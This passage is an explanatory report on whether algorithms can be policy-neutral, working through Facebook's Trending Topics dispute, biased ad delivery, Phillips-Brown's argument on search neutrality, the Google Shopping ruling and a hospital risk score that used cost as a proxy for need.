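# Policy-neutral and policy-directed algorithms: when an engineering choice is a choice of social values

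## Where the distinction comes from and what it says

A policy-neutral algorithm is one that people expect to return a computed result that nobody has adjusted to fit a view of what is fair or desirable. A policy-directed algorithm is deliberately designed or adjusted to advance a social or editorial policy. Tene and Polonetsky (2017) proposed the two terms in *Taming the Golem*, a law journal article. Omer Tene was then a senior fellow at the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, and Jules Polonetsky was its chief executive. They were writing about search engines, news feeds, dating apps and delivery maps, as well as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. Their opening example was a dispute about a small box on Facebook's website.

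### The Trending Topics dispute

In January 2014, Facebook added Trending Topics, a box separate from the main News Feed that listed subjects many users were discussing. On 9 May 2016, six months before the US presidential election, the technology site Gizmodo published claims by anonymous former workers that the people who ran the list had routinely suppressed conservative news and promoted topics they favoured. The next day John Thune, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. As DW reported in *Facebook denies anti-conservative bias* (2016), Thune objected, among other things, to Facebook presenting the list as the work of a "neutral, objective algorithm" if people were shaping it.

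Facebook denied the bias. In *Information About Trending Topics*, Osofsky wrote for the company that software, not people, surfaced the topics, and that its guidelines forbade reviewers to suppress political perspectives. The Guardian printed a leaked version of the 28-page guidelines on 12 May, and Facebook quickly published its own, Fortune (2016) reported. But people were largely responsible for the overall mix of topics, as MPR News explained in *Amid allegations of bias, Facebook explains how 'Trending Topics' works* (2016). The leaked version also included instructions for editors on how to "inject" or "blacklist" a topic. *Release of Facebook 'trending news' guidelines raises new questions*, in The Christian Science Monitor, noted that this seemed to contradict what a Facebook executive had said earlier that week.

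On 23 May Facebook (2016) described the procedure in a letter to Thune. Software looked for unusual increases in the number of posts on a subject, scanned headlines from a list of news sites, and put what it found in a queue. Reviewers Facebook had hired through the contractor Accenture then worked through the queue. They set aside about half of the topics at some point, mostly because the word did not refer to a real event; for example, "#lunch" spikes every day around noon. They also removed duplicates, dropping "Argentina/Paraguay" and keeping "#CopaAmerica", and wrote a short description of each topic they accepted. They could replace a badly named topic with a better one, which staff called injection. They could also raise a topic's prominence. A story that led the coverage at five of ten named outlets, among them Fox News, The New York Times and BuzzFeed News, counted as "national"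 and became slightly more likely to appear; a story that led at all ten counted as "major". Finally, software tailored the list to each user's interests.

Facebook's investigators found no systematic political bias. They examined more than 3,000 reviewer decisions from the previous 90 days and classed topics as liberal or conservative by the declared politics of the users who posted about them. Reviewers had accepted, removed and boosted the two kinds at almost the same rates. This is fair evidence about the spring of 2016 and weaker evidence about earlier years. The company was investigating itself, it could not reconstruct reliable logs from before December 2014, and it conceded that a reviewer might have acted from an improper motive. The investigators also found a rule that could have biased the list unintentionally. Until July 2015, reviewers could not accept a topic unless the first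 twelve posts about it included one from a news organisation, a primary source or a verified page. Stories that the large outlets ignored may therefore have trended late or not at all.

In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Thune Statement on Facebook Response to Questions About “Trending Topics” Bias Allegations*, Thune thanked the company and returned to the point about the label. He said that the system relied on human judgment more than Facebook had acknowledged, and that the goal was transparency rather than regulation.

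In late August 2016 Facebook made its Trending Topics list more automatic and dismissed the journalists who had been running it. According to Facebook's *Search FYI*, people would still confirm that each topic matched a real event, but they would no longer write descriptions. Within days the list carried a false report that Fox News had fired its presenter Megyn Kelly for supporting Hillary Clinton, and the report stayed up for hours, according to Engadget's *Facebook highlights false news story in its trending topics* (2016). Facebook told CBS News that its editors had mistaken the story for a genuine one, according to the Star-Advertiser's *Facebook changes to Trending Topics questioned after blunder*, so the human check also failed.

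By November the public complaint had reversed, and critics faulted Facebook for letting invented stories spread, including one in which the pope endorsed Donald Trump. Zuckerberg called it "crazy" to think that such stories had influenced the election (Ortutay, *Zuckerberg*, 2016). Two days later he promised better tools for flagging hoaxes, but added that the company must be "extremely cautious about becoming arbiter of truth" (Morris, *Zuckerberg Responds to Accusations that Facebook Influenced the Election*, 2016). In December Facebook brought in outside fact-checkers. Stories they identified as fake would carry a "disputed" flag with a link to an explanation, and might also appear lower in the News Feed (Mosseri, *Addressing Hoaxes and Fake News*, 2016). By June 2018 Facebook routinely ranked stories lower if the checkers rated them false, which it said cut their future views by more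 than 80% on average (*Hard Questions*, 2018).

Within six months, critics had attacked the company first for editing a list that people thought was automatic, and then for not editing enough. Tene and Polonetsky compared the two complaints and asked which kind of algorithm the critics had wanted.

### The two definitions

Tene and Polonetsky describe policy-neutral algorithms as processes "largely expected to provide a neutral, objective, mathematical result". Thune's letter had used two of the same adjectives. Their examples are questions that the data can answer: which location would be the most profitable for a new business, or which result users click on when they search for the word "Jew". An algorithm is neutral in this sense when nobody has adjusted its results to make them more ethical. Tene and Polonetsky write that the results may or may not be just, and that the data behind them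 may carry old inequities.

Policy-directed algorithms serve "intentional top-down editorial or policy directed choices". One example is an imaginary dating app that steers users towards people of other faiths because its designer wants to promote equity, whatever the odds of a successful date. Coffee Meets Bagel, a real dating app, tended to match users with people of their own race even when they had ticked "no preference" for ethnicity. Its makers said their data showed that users preferred their own ethnicity whatever they had ticked. Tene and Polonetsky count Coffee Meets Bagel as policy-neutral, although many people would find its results more troubling than those of the imaginary app.

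The first definition refers to what users expect, and the second to what a designer intends. Usually both lead to the same classification. Google's ordinary search results are policy-neutral because users want to see what is on the web. Its advertising is policy-directed because nobody expects advertisements to be the unaltered truth and Google sets ethical standards for them. When the company banned advertisements for payday loans in 2016, it changed what went into the system to protect borrowers. Facebook's Trending Topics is harder to classify. Some users assumed that a machine filled the box, but people were editing it. According to Facebook's evidence, they were not doing so to further a political agenda.

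The terms "policy-neutral" and "policy-directed" grew out of a suggestion by the data scientist Gilad Lotan, who distinguished "unsupervised" algorithms, which let a pattern emerge from the data, from "supervised" ones, which draw on specific data to reach a specific objective. Tene and Polonetsky changed the words because, as they acknowledged, people supervise even "unsupervised" algorithms.

Tene and Polonetsky also limited the distinction to cases in which the algorithm itself causes the result. Street Bump, an app that Boston introduced in 2013, used the motion sensors in drivers' phones to report potholes. It reported more potholes in wealthy districts, where more people had smartphones and used the app. Tene and Polonetsky attributed this to the city's inequality, not to any weighting in the software, so they did not ask whether Street Bump was neutral or directed.

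### A bright line, then a spectrum

The idea that technical things carry values was already old by 2017. *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1980) examined the claim that machines and structures can embody "specific forms of power and authority". In Winner's best-known example, which historians have since disputed, the planner Robert Moses deliberately built low overpasses on Long Island to achieve a social effect. Winner also discussed technologies with political effects that apparently nobody had planned. *Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman and Nissenbaum, 1996) extended the question to software. It sorted bias by whether it already exists in society and its institutions, arises from technical constraints, or emerges only when people use a system. In 2017 the mathematician Cathy O'Neil went further and wrote that there "is no such thing as a morally neutral algorithm". *Fairy Dust,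 Pandora's Box… or a Hammer* (2017), a reply in Cato Unbound, quotes and disputes that sentence.

Tene and Polonetsky grant most of this. They write that people build every algorithm and train it on selected data, and even that its parameters are "never neutral". But they argue that a true statement about all algorithms can hide a difference between some of them. Any program needs some editing to make its results clear and readable. They say a "bright line" separates such small-scale engineering from deliberately building in a designer's values.

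Two pages later they qualify this, admitting that in practice the distinction "is not always crisp". For example, a content provider may edit a list of news items to remove repetition, or an editor may add a short summary to each item and so introduce a bias. They conclude that algorithms lie on a spectrum between the two types. They also expect that some decisions will be impossible to classify, such as what a self-driving car should do when it cannot avoid a crash.

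Their example of the news list closely resembles Trending Topics, and the steps in Facebook's letter illustrate the spectrum. Throwing out "#lunch" and merging two names for one football tournament belong near the neutral end. Writing descriptions of topics is a little further along. Boosting whatever ten chosen outlets put at the top is further still, because it favours no party by design, but somebody had to decide that those ten were good judges of what matters. The hardest case is "Ferguson", a topic that reviewers added by hand, named after the Missouri town where a police officer had shot the teenager Michael Brown. Facebook said that its software at the time failed to surface subjects that people discussed very heavily for long periods, and that adding the topic made up for the error. If so, the addition was a repair, but it was also a human decision to show people a politically charged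 story that the software had not shown them.

The two statements are perhaps compatible if the bright line concerns the designer's intention and the spectrum concerns the finished system. A designer either set out to promote a value or did not, but the resulting system may contain any amount of editing. Tene and Polonetsky do not say this, and their example of the summaries does not fit it well, since an editor can slant a summary without meaning to.

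### Two rules

A company that wants a different outcome from the one its algorithm computed can leave the output unchanged and respond to it afterwards. For example, a retailer may open a shop in a poor neighbourhood although its software predicts a low profit there. Similarly, when searches for the word "Jew" returned links to hate groups, Google left the results in place and put a notice at the top of the page to explain them. Tene and Polonetsky prefer this course for policy-neutral algorithms, chiefly because they fear that edited results would hide social problems and make companies the judges of moral questions.

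Their fullest example is Amazon. In April 2016 Bloomberg reported that the company's free same-day delivery excluded predominantly black postal districts, to varying degrees, in six large American cities. In one city, the neighbourhoods on every side of the excluded area had the service. Amazon replied that it had considered logistics and where its Prime subscribers were concentrated, and that race had played no part. After protests it promised to serve all the neighbourhoods. Tene and Polonetsky interpret the original coverage as the result of a policy-neutral calculation, and the promise to extend it as a policy decision that overrode that result.

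The alternative is to alter the output and say so. Their example is a navigation app that sends a driver home by a longer route to reduce congestion in the city. Even if the purpose is good, the driver asked for the quickest route and should know that this one serves another purpose. They ask the company to disclose that it manages the results and, in certain cases, which principles it follows. They do not ask it to disclose source code, which most people could not read.

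Facebook used both methods against false news. A "disputed" flag adds information to a story without changing its rank. Moving the story down alters the ranking, and Facebook announced that it was doing so. But the affair is a less clear-cut model of disclosure than Tene and Polonetsky suggest. They write that Facebook concluded transparency was the best remedy and then released its editors' guide, whereas Fortune reports that the release followed The Guardian's leak.

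The law applies to both policy-neutral and policy-directed algorithms. Tene and Polonetsky note that lenders must not distinguish between borrowers by race, whether or not a computer makes the decision.

### The parts of a decision system

To follow either rule, a company has to know what its "output" is and at which points somebody could have changed it. Suppose, for example, that a firm receives 1,000 applications for call-centre jobs, can interview 100 people, and wants software to help pick them.

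The firm begins with an *aim*, which is what the system is for. Here the managers want to find the applicants who would do the job well. They could instead have chosen to find the cheapest applicants, or those likely to stay longest.

The firm's records have no column for "does the job well", so somebody has to choose a measurable quantity to stand in for it, called the *target variable*. The firm chooses whether a supervisor rated a new employee "good" after the first year. If it had chosen the number of calls the employee handled per hour, the software would have learned to look for different people.

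The *training data* are the past cases from which the software learns. In this example, they are the applications and later ratings of 2,000 earlier recruits. Someone decides how many years to go back, what to do about missing ratings and which facts to copy from the application forms. The data include no ratings for applicants the firm turned away, and copying more forms would not supply them.

From these cases the computer works out a *model*, a formula that turns facts about an applicant into a prediction. The computer finds the weights in the formula. The developers choose what kind of formula it is, which facts may enter it and which errors count as serious. Say that they allow only two facts, years of experience and the mark out of 100 in a short test, and that training produces this:

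z = −2 + 0.4 × (years of experience) + 0.03 × (test mark)

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The second line converts z into a number between 0 and 1, called the *score*, which the firm reads as the probability that the applicant would earn a good rating. An applicant with three years of experience and a test mark of 60 has z = 1 and a score of 0.73. Another, who has never had a job but got 75 in the test, has z = 0.25 and a score of 0.56. The developers still have to decide how to report the scores. If they report them as grades from A to D, they may put these two applicants in the same grade or in different ones.

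The firm then chooses a *cut-off*, the score above which it invites an applicant to an interview. Only the first applicant gets an interview if the cut-off is 0.6, but both do if it is 0.5. The choice depends not on the formula but on how many interviews the recruiters have time for and whether the managers think a wasted interview is worse than missing a good applicant.

The last choice is the *display*, which is what the recruiters see on the screen. The developers can list everyone above the cut-off by score, or alphabetically with the scores hidden. Recruiters given a ranked list will probably start at the top, and some may not reach the bottom.

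Suppose that the managers also want to give more people a first job, and that the law allows them to. Under the first rule, they leave the scores and the ranking alone and separately decide to invite ten inexperienced applicants from below the cut-off. Under the second, they have the software add 0.1 to the score of anyone without experience, and they tell recruiters and applicants about the addition. This raises the second applicant's score from 0.56 to 0.66, above the cut-off of 0.6. But the developers could also remove years of experience from the model and retrain it on the test mark alone. Provided that a better mark still goes with a better rating, the second applicant then ranks above the first, although nobody has changed a computed score. By Tene and Polonetsky's definition, this is engineering if the developers removed experience because it predicted little, and policy if they removed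 it because they wanted more people to get a first job.

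## Fixing the aim and testing whether a value lies outside it

Tene and Polonetsky would judge the removal of experience from the call-centre model by the developers' motive. In other cases they use what users expect, or whether anyone altered the output. Their definition combines these three tests, which can conflict.

### Three tests in one definition

An algorithm is policy-directed under the test of *intention* if its designer set out to promote a view of what is fair or desirable. It is policy-neutral under the test of *expectation* if users think nobody has adjusted the result, and under the test of *editing* if nobody actually has. On Tene and Polonetsky's account, Google's ordinary search results are neutral by all three tests, but its advertising is harder to classify.

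Sweeney (2013), in *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, studied ads for Instant Checkmate, a company that sells public records about people. A Google search for her own name had produced an ad suggesting that she had been arrested, although the company had no arrest record for her. She collected 2,184 full names of real people whose first names were typical of black or white Americans, according to earlier research. She searched for each name on Google.com and on Reuters.com, a news site that carried Google's ads.

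On Reuters.com, between 81% and 86% of the Instant Checkmate ads for people called DeShawn, Darnell or Jermaine suggested an arrest. The figure for Geoffrey, Jill and Emma was between 23% and 29%. Across the whole sample on that site, a black-identifying name was 25% more likely to get such an ad. Exceptions included Dustin, a mostly white name with a rate of 81%. The ads appeared whether or not the company had an arrest record for anyone with that name.

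An advertiser could give Google several wordings for the same search. Google's software first treated them as equally likely to attract a click, then showed the most-clicked wording more and more often. This benefited both companies, because Instant Checkmate paid Google only when somebody clicked. Sweeney did not determine what caused the racial difference. Instant Checkmate might have supplied more arrest wordings for black-identifying names, though its founders said they had given Google the same text for groups of surnames. People might have clicked on those wordings more often when the name sounded black. The way Google stored ads for quick delivery might also have contributed.

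Tene and Polonetsky, more certain than Sweeney, write that the difference reflected the prejudice of the people who clicked, and compare Google's ad service to a mirror in front of a biased society. Sweeney's data do not establish this. By her counts, only 66 of the 432 Instant Checkmate ads on Google.com appeared for white-identifying names. A preference for clicking one wording over another would not by itself explain why the company's ads appeared so rarely for those names.

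But if Tene and Polonetsky are right about the clicks, nobody at Google wanted to link black names with arrests or altered the wording that the software had picked. By the tests of intention and editing, the choice of wording would then be policy-neutral. Tene and Polonetsky nevertheless call the advertising policy-directed because of users' expectations and Google's ethical standards. Those standards are a policy, but they determine which ads Google accepts and did not determine the choice of the word "arrested". Google's ad service therefore combined a deliberate policy on which ads to accept with a ranking that maximised clicks, so neither label fits the whole service.

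The expectation test also misclassifies the navigation app that takes drivers the long way home. Users expect the quickest route, so by this test the app is policy-neutral until the company discloses what the app does, and policy-directed afterwards, although the route is the same. Tene and Polonetsky clearly mean it to count as policy-directed from the start. Users' expectations matter a great deal when a company is deciding what to disclose, but they are poor evidence of how its software works.

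Intention is closer to what most people mean by a "policy", but an auditor can seldom observe it. A test based on intention also handles profit motives poorly. A company that uses its search engine to promote its own shop isn't pursuing any idea of fairness, yet its users have as much reason to object as the driver does. Tene and Polonetsky want companies to disclose financial motives, but those motives don't clearly fit either of their two definitions.

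### A definition based on the aim

In *Algorithmic neutrality*, Phillips-Brown (2023) starts instead from what a system is for. A tour guide's job is to show visitors the local sights, and a guide who keeps taking them to shops that pay a commission is not doing it neutrally. Many photocopiers are designed not to copy banknotes, but protecting the currency is outside a photocopier's purpose, which is to copy. Philosophers of science use a similar idea. A scientist who discards evidence that a virus escaped from a laboratory because publishing it might start a war has let a concern other than truth affect the research.

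Phillips-Brown concludes that an algorithmic system is neutral only if no value outside its aim affects how it delivers its results. The aim of a search engine is relevance, and that of a hiring tool is qualification. Profit and social justice are outside both aims. A system's aim is what that kind of system is for, not everything its owner hopes to gain from it. Phillips-Brown takes this point from the philosopher Jessie Munton, who observes that companies run all the major search engines for profit, but that making a profit is not part of a search engine's task.

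An external value *overrides* the aim when it puts a result that serves the aim less well above one that serves it better. In a search for "LeBron James", pages about the basketball player are more relevant than Phillips-Brown's academic website, so an engine that put the website first to please its owner would be overriding relevance. An external value *supplements* the aim when it settles an order that the aim leaves open. For some people who search for "suicide", pages that describe methods may be neither more nor less relevant than pages that try to dissuade them. An operator who puts the dissuading pages first is using the value of preserving life to settle the order.

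Neither is good or bad in itself. A search engine should refuse to return images of child abuse, even though this overrides relevance for the people looking for them. Even Google's ordinary results, Tene and Polonetsky's model of a policy-neutral system, contain overrides that the company announces. According to Google's guide to its ranking systems, it may demote sites from which it has had to remove a lot of doxxing (private details published to expose someone). Such a site may be exactly what a searcher wants. Phillips-Brown imagines a market of forty search engines, each with a share below 3%, in which some openly promote their owners' products over more relevant pages. That might be fair, because users could easily switch to another search engine.

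The definition treats the two call-centre changes alike. Suppose the firm's aim is to find people who will earn a good rating, and that experience helps predict one. Adding 0.1 to the scores of inexperienced applicants then puts some weaker candidates above stronger ones to give people a first job. Removing experience from the model for the same reason has a similar effect, so both changes are overrides, although only the first alters a computed score. If experience does not help predict ratings, removing it is not an override, whatever the developers' motive.

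### Why a search engine cannot be neutral

Phillips-Brown argues that no search engine can be neutral in this sense, because relevance does not always determine which page should come first. Relevance has several dimensions. A page returned for "hurricane" may be more or less *about* hurricanes. It may discuss a salient hurricane, such as Katrina, or one that few people remember, such as Hortense. It may also discuss similar events, such as tornadoes, and contain a lot of information or very little.

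Suppose developers consider only aboutness and salience, and give each of three pages a score out of 10 on each criterion. Page A explains in detail how hurricanes form. Page B is a short article about Katrina and its aftermath. Page C mentions an obscure hurricane in passing.

| | Aboutness | Salience | Total with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page A | 9 | 3 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
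| Page B | 5 | 8 | 6.2 | 6.5 |
| Page C | 4 | 2 | 3.2 | 3.0 |

If *w* is the weight of aboutness and 1 − *w* the weight of salience, page A scores 3 + 6*w* and page B scores 8 − 3*w*. Page A therefore comes first when *w* is greater than 5/9, as it is at 0.6, and page B comes first when the weights are equal. The developers cannot determine from the idea of relevance whether *w* should be 0.5 or 0.6, but the engine has to put one of the pages first, so they must choose the weight on some other basis.

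Page C is worse than the others on both dimensions, so it comes last whatever the weights. Putting it above page A would override relevance, which nobody is forced to do. The proof shows only that external values must *supplement* relevance.

Two steps in the proof are open to question. Some philosophers hold that even when things differ on several dimensions, there is always a fact about which is better overall. Phillips-Brown needs only the claim that some pairs of pages have no correct order, which is hard to deny for A and B. The other doubtful step is the move from "something other than relevance" to "a value". A developer may have used equal weights because they were the software's default. The proof still works if "external value" means any consideration other than the aim, but then it does not show that every ranking expresses somebody's politics or commercial interests. A critic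 who thinks that a particular ranking does so needs separate evidence.

Phillips-Brown considers the objection that the searcher's purpose determines the weights. In an old story, a priest asks the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton says he does it because that is where the money is. The priest wants to know about Sutton's character, whereas another robber asking the same question might want to know about the takings and the risk of prison. If they typed the question into a search engine, different pages would be relevant to each. Phillips-Brown accepts this, and also that some purposes fix the weights completely. But a child who types "hurricanes" out of curiosity has no particular aspect in mind, so her purpose does not determine whether the explanation or the article on Katrina should come first.

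This reply is enough for the proof, which needs only some searches of this kind, but its practical importance depends on how common such searches are. Phillips-Brown suspects that many searches are partly exploratory, but offers no figures. A company that learned the weights from users' clicks would still have to decide whose clicks to count, and whether a click shows that a page was relevant or only that its headline was tempting.

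Another objection is that the engine could choose at random, since drawing lots is a familiar way of being neutral. Phillips-Brown replies with the case of a newspaper that can interview only one of six presidential candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans. A random draw can give the candidates equal chances or the parties equal chances, but not both. If the newspaper draws one of the six names, each candidate has a 1/6 chance, but the chance of a Republican being interviewed is 2/3. If it first draws a party and then a name from that party, each party has a 1/2 chance, but each Democrat has a 1/4 chance and each Republican only 1/8.

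The same difficulty arises with only two pages, because somebody still has to decide whether to draw the page or the weight at random. A coin toss between A and B gives each an even chance of coming first. If the engine instead draws the weight *w* at random, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, page A comes first only when *w* is above 5/9, which has a chance of 4/9.

### Cut-offs and joint aims

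Many systems that do not rank anything have the same problem. Phillips-Brown describes software that sorts foster children into low, medium and high risk of abuse if they return to their families. Its developers must decide how likely abuse has to be before the risk counts as "high". The threshold could be 10%, 20%, 21% or 50%, and the aim of identifying children at high risk does not determine which, just as the aim of finding good call-centre workers did not determine the firm's cut-off.

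Other systems have two aims that may conflict. Some American courts use software to help decide whether to hold a defendant before trial, and they care about both whether the defendant will commit a crime and whether he or she will fail to return to court. Suppose that one defendant is slightly more likely to commit a crime and another is slightly more likely to miss court. A single risk score has to rank one of them higher or rate them equal, and the two aims don't determine how much weight each should get. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that the pursuit of truth in science itself leaves some decisions to other values, and Phillips-Brown adds that the same may be true of prediction.

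The same applies to hiring, because qualification, like relevance, has many dimensions. Phillips-Brown concludes that neutrality is impossible for many, if not most, of the algorithmic systems that affect people's lives.

### What a company can still claim

In 2018 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told Congress that the company delivered its search results "in a neutral way". If he meant that nothing except relevance affected them, Phillips-Brown's argument shows that the claim cannot have been true. Phillips-Brown calls that standard *global neutrality* and distinguishes it from *local neutrality*, which excludes only values of a certain kind. For example, Google could claim that no political value affects its rankings, or critics could demand that its own financial interests not affect them. Google could meet either condition, and an investigator with access to its records could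 look for evidence that it had not.

A system can be locally neutral and still leave somebody with a reasonable complaint. Suppose that page A belongs to the P Party, which is struggling to become known, and page B to a famous rival. The developers give the two dimensions equal weight without thinking about politics, and the famous party comes first. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would have reflected relevance just as well and put the P Party first. The P Party can therefore reasonably complain that the company could have avoided the disadvantage without making the results less relevant. The Q Party, which owns page C, has no such complaint, because no choice of weights would help it. Small businesses are in the P Party's position when developers weight salience heavily, since people have usually heard of their larger competitors.

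It is less clear what the P Party can ask for. If the developers change the weights, the famous party falls to second place and can make the same complaint. Phillips-Brown suspects, but does not prove, that every set of weights favours somebody politically. The P Party can hardly demand weights that disadvantage nobody, but it can demand a reason for the weights chosen. A company can give one if it has tested several sets of weights and found that one helps users find what they want sooner, but not if it just accepted a default.

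This also answers the worry that accusations of bias are meaningless if no search engine is neutral. In 2014 the media scholar Tarleton Gillespie argued that calling a search algorithm biased implies that an unbiased judgment of relevance exists, but that none does. Phillips-Brown replies that such judgments often do exist, as with the pages about LeBron James, so it makes sense to complain when an external value overrides them. Where relevance doesn't settle the order, an external value has to, so it is pointless to complain that one was used, though people can still object to the choice of value.

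### Foundem and Google Shopping

The argument about search neutrality began with Foundem, a small British price-comparison site that Adam and Shivaun Raff founded in 2005. On 26 June 2006 Google changed its algorithm, and Foundem fell from the top three results to somewhere in the seventies. It remained near the top on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine, but never recovered from the loss of visitors. The Raffs began to campaign for "search neutrality", which Adam Raff defined in The New York Times in 2009 as the principle that search engines should have no editorial policies except that results be comprehensive, impartial and based solely on relevance.

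Grimmelmann (2010), in *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality*, examined eight meanings that campaigners had given "search neutrality" and concluded that none would make a sensible regulation. He argued that treating all websites equally makes no sense, because people use a search engine to tell them apart. A rule that engines must return only "good" results would let a regulator decide what people may see. His blog post of the same title (2011) explains that Raff's own standard, relevance, is too vague for a regulator to enforce. Search always involves guessing what different people want. Yahoo had kept Foundem near the top, but this did not impress him. He asked, "Who is to say that Yahoo! was right and Google was wrong?" (quoted in Goldman, 2011, *Grimmelmann on “Search Neutrality”*).

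Phillips-Brown's argument supports him on this point. If relevance does not determine the weights, two search engines can both rank by relevance alone and still put the same site in very different places. Foundem's fall might have been an override, or it might have come from a change in weights unrelated to Google's interests. We cannot tell which from the rankings of other companies.

Grimmelmann (2014), in *Speech Engines*, suggested comparing a search company's ranking with its own opinion. Search companies constantly measure how satisfied users are with their results. If Google knows that most people who search for "tomato" would prefer tomato.org, but shows them tomato.com first, it is deceiving them, even though neither order is objectively correct. Under this test, a regulator doesn't have to define relevance. However, the test requires access to the company's measurements, and it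 would not catch a company that sincerely believed in a self-serving measure.

The US Federal Trade Commission took a similar approach when it closed its investigation of Google in January 2013. It accepted Google's prominent display of its own maps, flight listings and other specialised content because it concluded that the company's main goal had been to answer users' questions quickly and satisfy them better. In this report's terms, the commission decided that the prominent display served the aim of search.

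The European Commission reached a different conclusion about Google's shopping results. In June 2017 it fined Google about €2.4 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service in 13 European countries. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion* (2024), Google displayed results from its own service at the top of the page, in boxes with pictures and text. Results from competing services were ordinary blue links, and Google's adjustment algorithms could push them down the page but did not do the same to Google's own results.

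Phillips-Brown uses the case as the main example of an override, arguing that Google put its own pages above more relevant ones. The Court's summary describes unequal treatment but does not compare the relevance of individual pages. The unequal treatment is still strong evidence of an override, because if Google had been confident that its own pages were the most relevant, it could have applied the same adjustments to them as to everyone else's.

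Google appealed twice. In 2021 the EU's General Court upheld the fine but annulled one part of the decision, because the Commission had not proved that the practice could harm competition in general search, as opposed to shopping search. On 10 September 2024 the Court of Justice dismissed the remaining appeal, and its judgment on the 2017 decision is final (legal commentary, Mondaq). Google told Euronews (2024) that the changes it made in 2017 to comply had worked.

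The judgment does not require search engines to be neutral. The Court said that a dominant company does not generally break competition law just by treating its own products better than its rivals' products. Google broke the law because of the characteristics of this market and the circumstances of the case. The EU's newer Digital Markets Act goes further and forbids the largest technology companies from favouring their own services on their own platforms. In September 2024 the EU was still investigating whether Google Search complied with it, according to CosmeticsDesign-Europe's *Google loses €2.4bn antitrust case in EU* (2024).

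### A test, and who decides the aim

Phillips-Brown's definition suggests a procedure that a developer, buyer or auditor can apply to any two results whose order is in dispute:

1. Write down the aim in one sentence, and list the measures that count towards it. Do this before looking at the results.
2. Compare the two results on each measure. If one is at least as good on all of them and better on some, it should come first.
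3. If it does not come first, find out what put the other one above it. Unless the cause is a mistake, it is an external value overriding the aim.
4. If each result is better on some measure, find out who chose the weights and why, and whether other defensible weights would reverse the order. Whatever settled the weights is supplementing the aim.

The procedure does not depend on the motives a company admits to, and it treats profit like any other external value. But every step after the first depends on how the aim is described. Of the two call-centre applicants, one had more experience and the other a better test mark. If the aim is to find people who will earn a good rating, the model predicts that the experienced applicant is the better choice, and adding 0.1 to the other's score is an override. If the aim is to find people who are "well qualified", and both experience and test marks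 count towards that, each applicant is better on one measure, and the same 0.1 may be only a supplement. A firm could also define its aim as building a staff that includes people in their first job, in which case the addition is not external.

The aim of Google's advertising can also be described in more than one way. If the aim is to earn money from clicks, software that learns to show arrest ads for black-identifying names serves that aim, but if it is to show people useful ads, the money is an external value. The makers of Coffee Meets Bagel thought their app was for arranging successful dates, but a user who had ticked "no preference" might have thought it was for finding people according to the preferences they had stated.

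Munton's appeal to what a kind of thing is for gives some protection against this. Google cannot make self-promotion part of the aim of a search engine just by saying so, because people already know what search engines do. People agree much less about what a news feed is for, and hardly at all about what a tool is for when one company has built it for one purpose. Phillips-Brown acknowledges that the definition takes the aim as given, and that an aim may itself favour some groups or ways of life over others, even when nobody intends it to. In *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), a US Supreme Court case about YouTube's recommendations, some justices likewise assumed in their questions that the aim was to match users' interests.

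When the aim of a service is in dispute, its users' expectations are good evidence of that aim, even though they could not show how Google's software chose an advertisement. They are especially good evidence when they come from the company's own description of the service. A driver who installed an app that promised the quickest route can hold the company to that aim. A job applicant usually has no such promise to point to, because the employer bought the software and the applicant never saw the description. In that case the employer can fix the aim by writing it into the contract before the supplier builds the model. Otherwise, either of them could redescribe the aim to fit the results.

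## Choosing what to predict and how to weigh it

An employer can write the aim of a hiring tool into a contract but still has no direct measure of who does the job well. Hospitals likewise have no direct measure of who needs the most care. In the best-documented case, developers used patients' medical bills as a proxy for need and unintentionally built software that passed over many sick black patients for a programme meant for people as sick as they were.

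### Cost in place of need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied software that American hospitals and insurers use to choose patients for "high-risk care management". These programmes give people with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. They are expensive, so places are limited. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people a year.

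The software took a year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, and predicted total medical spending in the following year. It did not use race. At the large academic hospital that supplied the data, patients at or above the 97th percentile of scores automatically qualified for the programme. Other patients above the 55th percentile were referred to their own doctor, who considered whether to enrol them.

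The researchers compared 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. They had medical records as well as scores, so they could check whether black and white patients with the same score were equally ill. If R is the score and Y is what later happens to the patient, the score favours neither group when

E[Y | R, black] = E[Y | R, white]

That is, at every score the average Y is the same for both groups. Whether the equation holds depends on what Y is. It held approximately when Y was spending. At the median score, subsequent spending averaged $5,147 for black patients and $4,995 for white patients. It failed when Y was health, since at the 97th percentile black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

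Both results were possible because black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but insurance does not provide transport to a clinic or time off work. Distrust and doctors' behaviour may also matter. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial in which black patients randomly assigned to a black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor.

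This is *measurement bias*, a systematic gap between the target variable and the thing it stands for. Suppose two patients each need care worth $10,000, but one receives all of it and the other receives $8,200 worth. A perfect predictor of spending will rank the first patient higher. Random errors in the bills tend to cancel out over thousands of patients. This gap always favours the same group, so more data of the same kind will not remove it. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* uses the term more broadly, for any faulty recording, such as blood-oxygen readings that vary in accuracy with skin colour, and calls a poor choice of target "labeling bias".

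According to *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, a conventional validity check would have passed cost as a reliable measure. That is true of a check that compares predicted spending with actual spending. But Obermeyer and colleagues found the gap through another ordinary check, comparing the scores with diagnoses and laboratory results that the hospital already had on record.

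### What happened when the target changed

Obermeyer and colleagues report two sets of figures for the share of black patients selected, and the two measure different things. In the better-known set, the black share of patients who qualified automatically rises from 17.7% to 46.5%. This comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation measures the size of the disparity, not the result a hospital would get by training the software on a different target.

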